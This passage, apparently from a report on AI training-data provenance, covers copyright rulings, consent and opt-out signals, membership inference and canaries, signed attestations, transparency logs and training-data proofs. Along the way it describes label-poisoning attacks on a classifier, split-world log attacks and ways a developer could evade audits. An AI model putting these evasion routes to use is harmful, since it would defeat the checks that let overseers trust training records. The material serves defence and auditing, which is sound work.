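- Training on the books was fair use. He called it highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the original books, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and nobody outside the company received it.
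- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the copies even after deciding not to train on them.

Judge Alsup ruled that buying a book later did not excuse the earlier piracy, though it might affect damages. In the algebra of withdrawn sources, if a text has one pirated source and one purchased source, setting the pirated one to zero leaves the text in the dataset, but the company may still owe money for the pirated copy it deleted.

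A company that relies on fair use has to prove the facts behind it, and Anthropic had not submitted evidence of which copies it used for training. It produced a spreadsheet showing the make-up of several training mixtures, then withdrew it. Alsup held the missing information against the company and refused to approve the copies its engineers had made for other purposes, because he couldn't tell what those were.

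For the scanned books, a custody record linking each file to a receipt would have been the company's best evidence. A developer could reasonably worry that a detailed record would also give its opponents evidence, and the pirate libraries' addresses and download dates would certainly have done so here. But the company's opponents obtained damaging emails anyway.

The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them.

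The parties had to turn more than seven million files into a list of works with owners. LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror had catalogues with fields for title, author and ISBN. The settlement covered books from those two libraries, but not from Books3, which had only filenames. A book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within certain time limits, so authors whose books were never registered got nothing from the settlement.

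Copyright owners could look up their books on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Those due to be paid had until 20 November to dispute how the money for a book would be divided. The first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, were expected shortly afterwards. The rights-holder field can therefore be contested even for a published book with an ISBN, an identifier that web pages don't have.

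### Other courts, other grounds

Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, took a different view of acquisition two days after Alsup's order. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) records that he found Meta's use highly transformative and ruled for the company because the thirteen authors had no evidence of harm to their market. He didn't give developers general permission. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) describes the decision as finding that such training is usually *not* fair use, and attributes Meta's win to the authors' poor lawyering.

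The first US appeal ruling on the subject came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld the finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross, a defunct startup, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as copyrightable. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect parties in such cases to test its reasoning soon.

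The largest dispute, a dozen combined cases against OpenAI before Manhattan judge Sidney Stein, is still undecided. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. In one of these, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If Stein agrees, the source field of a rights entry would matter even for copies used only in training.

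The right to use an item also depends on the country. *World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists a German regional court's decision that a nonprofit's dataset fell within an exception for data mining, and an English ruling that Stability AI was not liable to Getty Images for secondary infringement. Because "fair use" is an argument for one country, a developer that records only that would do better to record the facts that have mattered to courts, such as whether it paid for the copy, what it used the copy for, and when it deleted it.

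### When consent is missing

Personal data raises a similar problem, but the permission has to come from the person the data is about, as well as or instead of the copyright owner. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company turned on face recognition by default for most users, while telling them the feature needed their agreement. It then combined millions of faces from their photos with public datasets to develop its own face-recognition technology. It also kept the photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them.

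The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts on its Ever app, along with any face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) from users who had not expressly consented. The company also had to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly with biometric data from Ever's users.

The order treated embeddings and models differently. Each embedding belonged to one user, so a record of that user's consent could exempt it from deletion. A model combined information from all users, and the order made no exception for the information that came from users who had consented. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading people, not of losing their consent forms, but a company that did get consent and can't show it would struggle to rebut the same accusation. Before it started training, it would need a record for each photo of the wording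 the user saw, the user's response and the date of any withdrawal.

### What an opt-out can express

Most websites neither grant a licence nor ask for one, but a crawler may find a signal that the site's owner objects to being copied. In the European Union, this signal can determine whether a copy is lawful, because companies may mine publicly available works unless the rights holder has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice.

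The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a site names crawlers and the parts of the site they shouldn't visit. Its rules apply to a crawler regardless of how the pages it collects will be used. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know the name of every AI company's crawler, and it has no good option if a company uses one crawler for both.

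Use of these signals rose quickly once publishers learned what developers were doing with their pages. The Data Provenance Initiative's later audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined 14,000 web domains that supply AI training datasets. In one year, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a popular dataset from a 2019 crawl, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, so a developer that checked only robots.txt would have missed many objections. Whether terms bind a crawler when nobody has clicked to accept them is a separate legal question.

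The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signals about purpose. In the latest draft, dated 19 August, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two categories of use. A site that accepts search but objects to training could send

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

A developer reads each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If two signals conflict, the stricter one applies, although a contract can override both.

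The categories are narrower than they sound. "Train-ai" covers only models used to generate content, so a developer could train a quality filter on the newspaper's articles without going against the signal. "Search" excludes summaries. A chatbot that looks up an article and summarises it, without training on it, falls into neither category, so the newspaper's preference about that use is unknown. According to an IETF meeting summary, the group removed its disputed terms on AI output to concentrate on the core vocabulary.

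Small errors can also cancel an objection. If the newspaper types `Train-ai=n`, the capital letter makes the whole line invalid and every preference becomes unknown. If it sends `train-ai=n, train-ai=y`, only the last value counts. A developer should therefore store the line exactly as it arrived, since a stored result of "unknown" would hide that somebody had tried to object.

Keller and Thomson say that the vocabulary enforces nothing and that recipients choose whether to comply. The draft is marked as lacking the working group's consensus, although the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page had given August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard.

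A robots.txt file doesn't establish who owns a site's content. Unless a signal identifies its source, a crawler can assume only that the signal came from the server. A novelist whose first chapter appears on a bookseller's site can't object through the bookseller's file, and if someone reposts the chapter elsewhere, the bookseller's signal doesn't apply to that copy.

Dates matter because site owners can change their minds about AI training. Suppose a crawler copies a recipe site in March, the site adds `train-ai=n` in June, and the developer starts training in September. A check in September would find an objection that did not exist in March. Without a saved copy from March, neither the developer nor the site owner can show whether the objection was already there when the crawler copied the site. Whether the June signal should apply to the March copy depends on the law and the developer's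 own policy, but anyone deciding this needs both dates.

The crawler can save each site's file every time it fetches one and include the file's hash in the same signed batch as the pages. This adds little overhead because one file covers a whole site. The record is still the developer's own account, so a copy in an independent web archive would help corroborate it.

### Evidence from outside the company

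A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book can usually see only the model, not these entries. She might turn to membership inference, which tests whether a model behaves as if it has seen a particular text. The usual measure is loss, a number that is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. A suspiciously low loss on her book might seem to show that the company used it.

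Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't work as proof for a large commercial model. For the evidence to mean anything, the novelist has to show that a low loss would be unlikely if the company had *not* used her book. That is the test's false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = Pr( the test accuses the model | the model trained without the book )

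To measure directly how often the test wrongly reports that a model was trained on her book, a writer would have to remove the book from the company's dataset, retrain the model many times, and count the positive results. She doesn't have the dataset or the training method, and each training run would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers have tried three ways around these obstacles, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each.

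One way to estimate the test's false-positive rate is to run it on texts the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data ended. If the test rarely flags those texts as training data, its false-positive rate looks low. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict an older article better even if it saw neither. The relevant rate is also how often the test would flag the novelist's book across training runs that exclude it, which can differ from the rate for other texts. Suppose half of those runs would produce a model with a low loss on the book, while none would produce a low loss on the comparison texts. The comparison would suggest a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate is one half.

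Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces differences in style and subject, but it also limits the test to texts from those few weeks. If the company last crawled the source a year earlier, none of those texts were in the training data, and the test would find nothing even if the company had used everything older. Developers' stated cutoff dates also aren't always accurate.

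The third approach compares the published text with unpublished versions of it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability, because the book's publication led people to write about Harry Potter across the web, including on Wikipedia. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel, which some authors offered as evidence against OpenAI, is weak proof that it trained on the novel itself.

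Later work supports the practical side of this argument. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many comparison models of up to about a billion parameters, which an outsider can't afford to do. Their attacks beat guessing, but in realistic conditions they scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

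A novelist who uses membership inference in a civil court to show that a company trained a model on her book needs to know the test's error rate. The rate doesn't have to be tiny, because she only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, but an unknown rate could be 6 per cent or 60. Even without a known rate, the test might help her persuade a judge to make the company open its records.

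### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The cleanest is a random canary, a meaningless string that a publisher hides in a page before anyone crawls it. A newspaper could use one like this:

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, such as "vR8xJ4tG".
2. It picks one at random and puts it in the article's code, where a crawler will see it and readers won't. The other 999 stay private.
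3. When the model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the published string ranks first, the false-positive rate is at most

1 / 1,000 = 0.001

More generally, if a string ranks in the top *k* of *n*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*n*. Only *k* strings can be in the top *k* of a model that was not trained on the string, and the newspaper's random draw had no influence on which ones, so the chance that it drew one of them is at most *k*/*n*. This holds for any model, so nobody has to retrain it. The figure limits the chance of getting this result from a model that was not trained on the canary, not the chance that the company is innocent.

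If two articles have separately drawn canaries, the chance that both rank first by coincidence falls to one in a million. The newspaper has to report all the results, because selective reporting raises the chance of a false positive. With canaries in 100 articles, a model that was not trained on any of them would still rank at least one first about 9.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

The newspaper needs its own custody record. Otherwise it could check which string ranks first in the finished model and claim to have published that one. The newspaper could rule this out by publishing a commitment to the list and the draw before the article appears, and an independent archive could show that the string was on the page.

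The newspaper can check for a canary only if it has the model's loss, which a commercial service may not reveal. Text extraction or filtering may strip out the canary, so the company may have used the article even if the canary ranks low. A site that copied the whole page would have copied the canary too, so a high rank doesn't show where the company got the article. It's also too late to add a canary to a book that came out in 2019.

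A watermark spreads the signal through the text. Software uses a secret key to divide words into "green" and "red" ones, then writes or rewrites the text with slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on that text also tends to produce extra green words. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green words, where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 10¹⁴. They report that detection can work when as little as 5 per cent of the training text has the watermark. The drawback for the novelist is that software has to choose some of her words.

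Extraction needs no advance preparation. To test whether a model was trained on her text, a writer gives it the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-word passage had only two equally plausible choices at each word, it would have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, continuations, and the chance of an accidental match after a million prompts would be about one in a billion. The passage has to be unpredictable, since any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can count the plausible continuations of real prose exactly, but a few distinctive sentences have so many that an accidental match is very unlikely.

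Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that the large models they tested had not memorised most books, either wholly or in part. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *1984* almost entirely. Extraction is therefore more likely to help authors whose work is already widely available online, and a less famous novelist may find nothing even though the company used her book.

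A company can also block memorised text from reaching users. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books almost word for word, but software between the models and the public kept that text from users. Even with an extracted page of *The Herd*, Bartz could not have told whether it came from a pirated file or from the copy Anthropic bought. The evidence for that was in the company's files, and she had to sue to get it.

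## Keeping the record tamper-evident and having it checked

A company's own files are weak evidence if the company can rewrite them before anyone asks to see them. To prevent such rewriting, outsiders have to watch the record or hold part of it. Someone independent also has to check the data itself, because an unaltered record can still be false.

### A signature at every step

Suppose a European city records the traffic at its junctions to train a model that recognises trucks by sound. A contractor stores the recordings and sends them to a developer. The developer's software drops every clip with more than one vehicle. Paid listeners then label each of the remaining 9,600 clips "car", "truck", "bus" and so on.

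At each step, the custodian signs a statement of what went in, what came out and how. For the filtering step it might look like this:

```
output:     clips-filtered   sha256 9f2c...
input:      clips-raw        sha256 41ab...
code:       filter, version 3.2, sha256 c07e...
settings:   one vehicle per clip
time:       4 May, 10.15 to 10.52
signed by:  the developer's filtering server
```

The data should not change in storage, so the contractor only has to re-sign the same hash at intervals. When the data is transferred, the contractor signs the hash of what it sent and the developer signs the hash of what it received. During labelling, each listener signs a batch of clips together with the labels.

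A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes the standard form that attestations take in in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains. Each one has a subject (the output and its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself), all inside a signed envelope. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that the owner of a pipeline can also write a policy in advance that lists the steps, their order and who may carry out each one. A verifier then checks that each step's input hash equals the previous step's output hash. The two hashes will differ if someone swapped clips between filtering and labelling, and the filter's attestation will be missing if someone skipped that step.

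As Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true or complete, and the envelope doesn't stop anyone from deleting it.

How hard an attestation is to forge depends on what produces it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades this for software builds, in levels that SLSA's *Build* sets out:

- Level 0 requires nothing.
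- Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. The record may be unsigned, and forging it is trivial.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires a hardened platform, where one run can't influence another and the user's build steps can't reach the signing key. Most adversaries couldn't forge this record.

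Filtering a dataset, like building software, uses code to turn one set of files into another, so a developer could plausibly do it on a Level 3 platform. Labelling is different because the platform can attest that a listener pressed "car", but not that the listener heard a car. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns against treating a build attestation as automatic proof of human authority or of a system's safety.

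Somebody also has to refuse data that lacks attestations. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate before training that allows, quarantines or blocks each dataset or model. The gate verifies signatures and attestations "when present", so the operator has to decide what to do when they're absent. If unsigned files can pass, an attacker can avoid the signature check by removing the signature.

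Recording all this is practical. In *AuditWeave* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for data transformations, integrity protection made recording take 93 times as long, but a single processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second. At that rate, one core would take about 19 hours to record three steps for each of a billion texts.

### A log that outsiders watch

The developer has its own signing key, so it can sign a second history as easily as the original. It might sign a label file in May, discover something embarrassing in July, and sign a replacement dated May, whose signature would be as valid as the first.

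A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public or shared log that people can add to but can't change unnoticed. Take the earlier tree of four files, whose root was R, and suppose the operator adds two entries, E and F:

S = H( H(E) ‖ H(F) )

new root = H( R ‖ S )

A reader who saved R asks the operator for S, computes the new root from the two, and compares it with the one the operator signed. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the saved R would no longer produce the signed root. This check, called a consistency proof, stays short as the log grows.

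Sigstore is an open project for signing software. It gives signers a short-lived key tied to an identity they already have, such as an email account, so they don't have to guard a key for years. It then records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the latest version takes a few seconds to add an entry because it handles requests in batches. This version doesn't store the attestations, so custodians have to keep them.

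A developer can also keep its whole log private and publish only the root, as the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does. The root stays the same size even as the log grows with every recorded event.

A log entry doesn't prove that the data is genuine. If a thief steals the contractor's signing identity and signs a doctored dataset, the log will contain a valid entry for it. The benefit, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains, is that the thief can't remove the entry. Monitoring software can alert the contractor to a signature it didn't make, but if nobody runs it, the theft may go unnoticed.

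Web security has used such logs the longest. Browsers trust a website because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, these companies must log every certificate they issue, and they also undergo yearly audits. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) recounts that, despite the audits, several rogue certificates from one of these companies, Symantec, were found in the logs.

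The log's operator can cheat by keeping two versions. If the developer runs the log, it could show an auditor a version with the root of the clean labels and a customer a version with the root of the altered ones. Both readers' consistency proofs would pass, because each reader compares the log only with what they saw before. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) calls this a split-world attack, and gives the example of a government that shows a forged certificate only to the citizens it wants to spy on.

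Treitz used automated proof software to work out when Certificate Transparency can identify whoever caused a violation. The basic scheme can do so only if the log is honest. Treitz also examined browsers and found none that checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking would reveal which sites the user visits. Browsers instead accept the log's signed promise to add the certificate, typically within a day, and a dishonest log can break that promise.

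Chrome sends some of these promises, from users who have opted in, to a monitor at Google that checks whether the promised entries are in the log. Treitz shows that this kind of checking can remove the need for the log's operator to be honest. "Gossip", in which readers compare the roots they have seen, can't do this, because it can reveal that there are two versions of the log but not that the operator left a promised entry out of both. A dataset's buyer should therefore save the promise and later demand proof that the entry is in the log.

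Newer logs rely on witnesses, as Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes. These outside services countersign a log's root only after verifying that it extends the last one they signed. A witness has to store only the latest root of each log, so it costs little to run.

Who runs the witnesses matters. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a directory for looking up people's encryption keys and requires countersignatures from any two of three witnesses. A Google team runs one witness, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs both the third and the log. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show one version of the log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then countersign both itself. Each version would have the two signatures it needs, even though Google and Mullvad had behaved honestly. Requiring all three signatures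 would prevent this, but then one witness going offline would stall the log.

Witnessing is also new. When Sigstore launched Rekor v2, it described witnessing as coming soon, and Transparency.dev lists a production witness as still in preparation.

### Trusted hardware and checks at loading

A log can't show whether the developer's server really ran version 3.2 of the filter. A trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, can help by signing a statement of which code it ran with a key that the machine's administrator can't read.

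Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, combines such hardware with attestations and a log. Its software runs the pipeline inside the trusted environment, hashes everything that enters or leaves the pipeline, and signs a record of each step with a key generated in that environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. The records go into the log, which is a modified version of Rekor.

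Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas while fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in every test. They call these results preliminary, and both models are tiny compared with a modern chatbot. They also note that attestation for GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, is still difficult to integrate.

Atlas is designed to catch cheating by cloud providers, hosting sites and the makers of datasets and models. It assumes that the chip, the signing keys, the verifiers and whoever runs the log can be trusted, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. These assumptions suit a developer who rents machines from a cloud company, but they are less safe when the developer owns the machines and can open them up. Spoczynski and colleagues also expect model vendors to run some of the logs, so the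 company under examination might be running a log that Atlas assumes is trustworthy.

Data can also change after its last check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a 2024 incident, in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the company's internal models, as a reason to check files every time someone uses them. This can be slow on a CPU, which needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its system hashes models and datasets on the GPU as they load, and was up to 269 times faster for models.

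Checking a dataset of 50,000 images took 13 per cent of the total time spent loading and preparing the data, compared with 41 per cent on an ordinary processor. For 40,000 short texts, the share was 5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on an ordinary processor. Storing the hashes and source labels made the datasets 5 to 6.5 per cent larger.

Training software shuffles the data, which is awkward because a Merkle root depends on the order of the items. Sentry instead treats each hash as a row of numbers and adds them up:

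total = h(item 1) + h(item 2) + ... + h(item *n*)

Addition gives the same total in any order, so Sentry can keep a running sum for each supplier and compare it with the total the supplier signed. But the sum isn't complete until the last item has loaded. By then the model may have trained on the whole dataset once, and if the totals differ, the developer has to discard that work.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that the suppliers who sign and the users who verify are secure, and that nobody has compromised the system of keys. Sentry therefore covers tampering anywhere between the supplier's signature and the GPU, but not poisoning that happened before the supplier signed.

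### One altered label

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested how much damage false labels can do, using about 9,600 traffic recordings from Melbourne. Dahme changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" and trained a small model on the result. The model classified 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the attack because trucks make up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most 2.7 percentage points. The attack is less surprising than it sounds because the 48 labels, though only 0.5 per cent of the dataset, were about 26 per cent of the truck clips used for training. Dahme tested only one model design, three times at each poisoning rate. One of the larger tests is hard to interpret because it reportedly changed 192 truck labels when the training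 set had only about 182 truck clips.

Dahme's defence is a Merkle tree in which each clip's leaf includes its label:

leaf = H( clip number ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of its spectrogram )

The model learns from spectrograms, which are pictures of the sound. Before loading any data, the training software recomputes the root, compares it with the signed one, and aborts if they differ. Dahme gives no running time for this check. The scheme works only if the signing keys are safe and the labels were right when someone signed them.

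If someone changes the label of clip 412 from "truck" to "car", the recording's own hash stays the same because the audio hasn't changed. The leaf changes, and so do the 14 hashes above it, ending with the root. Who detects the change depends on who made it.

If an outsider edits the file after the labelling company has signed the root, the training software computes a root that doesn't match the signed one and stops the run.

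If an employee of the developer makes the change, rebuilds the tree and signs the new root, the training software may accept it. But if the labelling company published its own root in a transparency log, a monitor can see that two parties have signed different roots for the same dataset. The developer then has to produce an attestation for a correction step or explain why there isn't one.

If the listener heard a truck but originally entered "car", no hash changes, because the correct label was never recorded. The signature is valid, the log is consistent and the training run goes ahead. To find the error, someone has to replay the clip or compare the label with a second listener's. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would also expose 48 such labels, unless the same listener labeled the test clips.

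A mismatched root doesn't show which label changed. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain*, build a separate tree for each column of a table, so that a verifier can narrow the change down to one cell, such as the label in row 412. In tests that varied the number of columns, building the trees took 4 to 30 times as long as hashing whole rows, but always less than a second. Their largest table had only 8,000 cells. The verifier can detect a change without an authentic copy to compare with, but needs one to locate it. Ali and Cassioli see the method mainly as a tool for investigating after the fact. If a company has already trained on the altered file, knowing that two labels changed rather than thousands could help it avoid a major incident response.

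### Deleting data from a permanent record

Suppose a pedestrian's voice is audible in clip 412, and she asks the developer to delete the clip under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The developer can delete the clip, but removing its log entry would break every later consistency proof.

The usual answer is to put only hashes in the log and keep the content somewhere it can be erased. Transparency logs have the same difficulty with erasure as blockchains, on which Europe's data protection regulators adopted their final advice on 7 July 2026, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, summed up the message in its headline, *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

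A plain hash can give away content that is easy to guess, as with the one-word label in the first Merkle tree. A computer that hashes 100 million values a second can try every ten-digit phone number in under two minutes. For this reason, Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses and uses a keyed function instead. Only the directory's operator can compute the function's output, but anyone can check it. When a user asks to leave, the operator stops answering questions about that address. The entry remains in the log, but only someone who saved an earlier answer can tell whose it is.

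The custodian of a dataset could get a similar effect by deleting the random string in a commitment along with the item. This works only if everyone who received the string also deletes it.

The legal position is unsettled too. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the regulators for not clarifying when hashing makes data anonymous, despite a recent ruling from the EU's top court. The regulators also acknowledge that correcting personal data may sometimes mean erasing it. That is a problem for logs, where the normal way to correct an entry is to add another one.

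Deletion also destroys evidence. Once clip 412 is gone, an auditor can't tell whether it contained a pedestrian's voice or a false label. Valsorda warns of the same problem in the directory, where losing an old key would look like hiding a malicious one. A developer facing a lawsuit could delete pirated books and claim to be protecting someone's privacy. This would be harder to get away with if the developer had to log a signed entry for each deletion, with the reason and the date of the request, and if an outsider checked a sample of the items before they were deleted. The drawback is that the outsider would see some of the data that people wanted erased.

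The custody record can contain personal data, such as the names of the listeners or the email addresses linked to their signatures. A developer can use worker numbers instead of names in the log and keep the list of names separately, where it can delete them.

### Who checks, and what they need to see

Checking a random sample of clips takes an auditor less time than listening to all 9,600. If 48 labels are false, a sample of about 580 clips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and checking it takes about ten hours at a minute a clip. When the auditor finds a false label, the custody record can be used to find the other clips that the same listener labelled.

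Random sampling is impractical for finding a few poisoned documents in a huge dataset. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, an auditor would have to read about 12 million, which would take 100 people a year. Sampling is much better for judging a record's overall reliability. If 300 randomly chosen licence entries are all correct, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the entries are wrong.

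The developer must not be able to choose or predict the sample. It should publish its Merkle root first, and the auditor should then pick the item numbers using a random source neither of them controls, such as the next public lottery draw. For each number, the developer hands over the item and its Merkle proof. An item it can't produce must count as a failure, because otherwise the developer could hide bad items by claiming to have lost them.

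How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim:

- To confirm that an item hasn't changed, the auditor needs the item, its proof and the root.
- To confirm that a filter worked as recorded, the auditor needs the filter's input, code and settings, and can run it again on a sample. This works for a filter that judges each text separately, but not for deduplication, which compares each text with the whole collection.
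- To confirm a label, the auditor has to listen to the clip.
- To confirm the right to use a book, the auditor needs the receipt or the contract.

The 2025 transparency index found that few large developers give outsiders direct access to their data. However, an auditor could work on a developer's premises to protect its trade secrets.

The people who check transparency logs today mostly pay for the work themselves or get money from the industry. The Open Source Security Foundation paid for Trail of Bits' work on monitoring Rekor, several organisations run witnesses for free, and Google runs the monitor that checks promises for Chrome. This is possible because checking hashes is cheap. Listening to clips and reading contracts costs far more, and the developer is the obvious party to pay for it. But an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.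 A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and having the developer pay.

Outside inspectors already check drug companies' records. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires software to keep a time-stamped audit trail whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the agency can review and copy the trail, so replacing a bad test result with a better one is risky. But the trail starts with the technician's first entry and can't show whether that entry is true. If the technician invents a result for a test that nobody ran, the trail will record only who entered it and when.

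Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton state drug laboratory in Massachusetts, faked results in criminal cases. According to Boston 25 News, prosecutors said she had admitted to "dry labbing", or falsifying test results. A sample's certificate could be wrong even if every seal and signature was in order from the police to the laboratory and back.

Custody checks caught Dookhan once, after she forged custody paperwork for 90 samples in June 2011. An inquiry by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health found that the irregularities came to light quickly. But the laboratory's directors played down the breach, and the laboratory stayed open until 30 August 2012. Other chemists had complained about her repeatedly, but supervisors told them it was none of their concern, according to GBH's *Report Dookhan sole bad actor in drug lab scandal* (2014).

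The state's Inspector General then spent 15 months investigating. Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014) blames chronic managerial negligence and poor training for allowing the misconduct. In an affidavit, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts (ACLUM, 2016) objected that the investigation had focused on samples to which Dookhan had allegedly added drugs, and that its report mentioned dry labbing only once. If that criticism is right, even the independent investigation concentrated on tampering, which custody records are good at exposing, and paid too little attention to invented results.

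Massachusetts' highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions in 2017 because of Dookhan's misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General. The office had also retested samples from the laboratory and published the results in 2016, which it could do only because the samples still existed. A developer that throws away its recordings once the listeners have finished will have nothing to retest, even if it has kept their signatures.

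## Proving which data a model was trained on

A developer can seal a dataset, log its Merkle root, let an auditor play back every clip, and then train its model on something else. It might be more tempted to train on the whole sealed dataset plus 1,000 undeclared test questions. Every hash, signature and log entry would still be correct, because these records cover only the dataset, not the model.

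Proof that a model was trained on particular data has to come from the training run, because hashing both the data and the finished model doesn't link them, and nobody can tell from a model's parameters which texts produced them. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model a batch of data and adjusts its parameters slightly. Each adjustment is called an update. If an outsider can check that a chain of updates leads from an agreed starting point to the finished model, and that every update used only a declared batch, the developer can't have secretly trained the model on the test questions.

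### What the proof has to rule out

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given model. The developer trains on a dataset D\* with settings M\*, such as the model's design and the random seeds, and gets a model W\*. It also keeps a witness J\*, which is evidence of the computation. The verifier has a test V, and an honest developer must nearly always pass it:

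Pr( V accepts D\*, M\*, J\*, W\* ) ≥ 1 − δ₁

A developer that reports a false dataset D, with whatever settings M and witness J make it look right, must nearly always fail:

Pr( V rejects D, M, J, W\* ) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, must be well below one half, and the second requirement covers every false report a developer could feasibly compute.

Choi and colleagues reject the obvious test, repeating the whole training run, because a government that did this would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. It also wouldn't get exactly the same model, because tiny hardware variations make each run come out slightly differently. A practical test has to use much less computing than training. They accept that such a test will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items, and aim to catch differences in a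 substantial fraction of the data. That is a reasonable aim for checking how much data a developer used, but the test could miss poisoning and contamination, which can both involve very few items.

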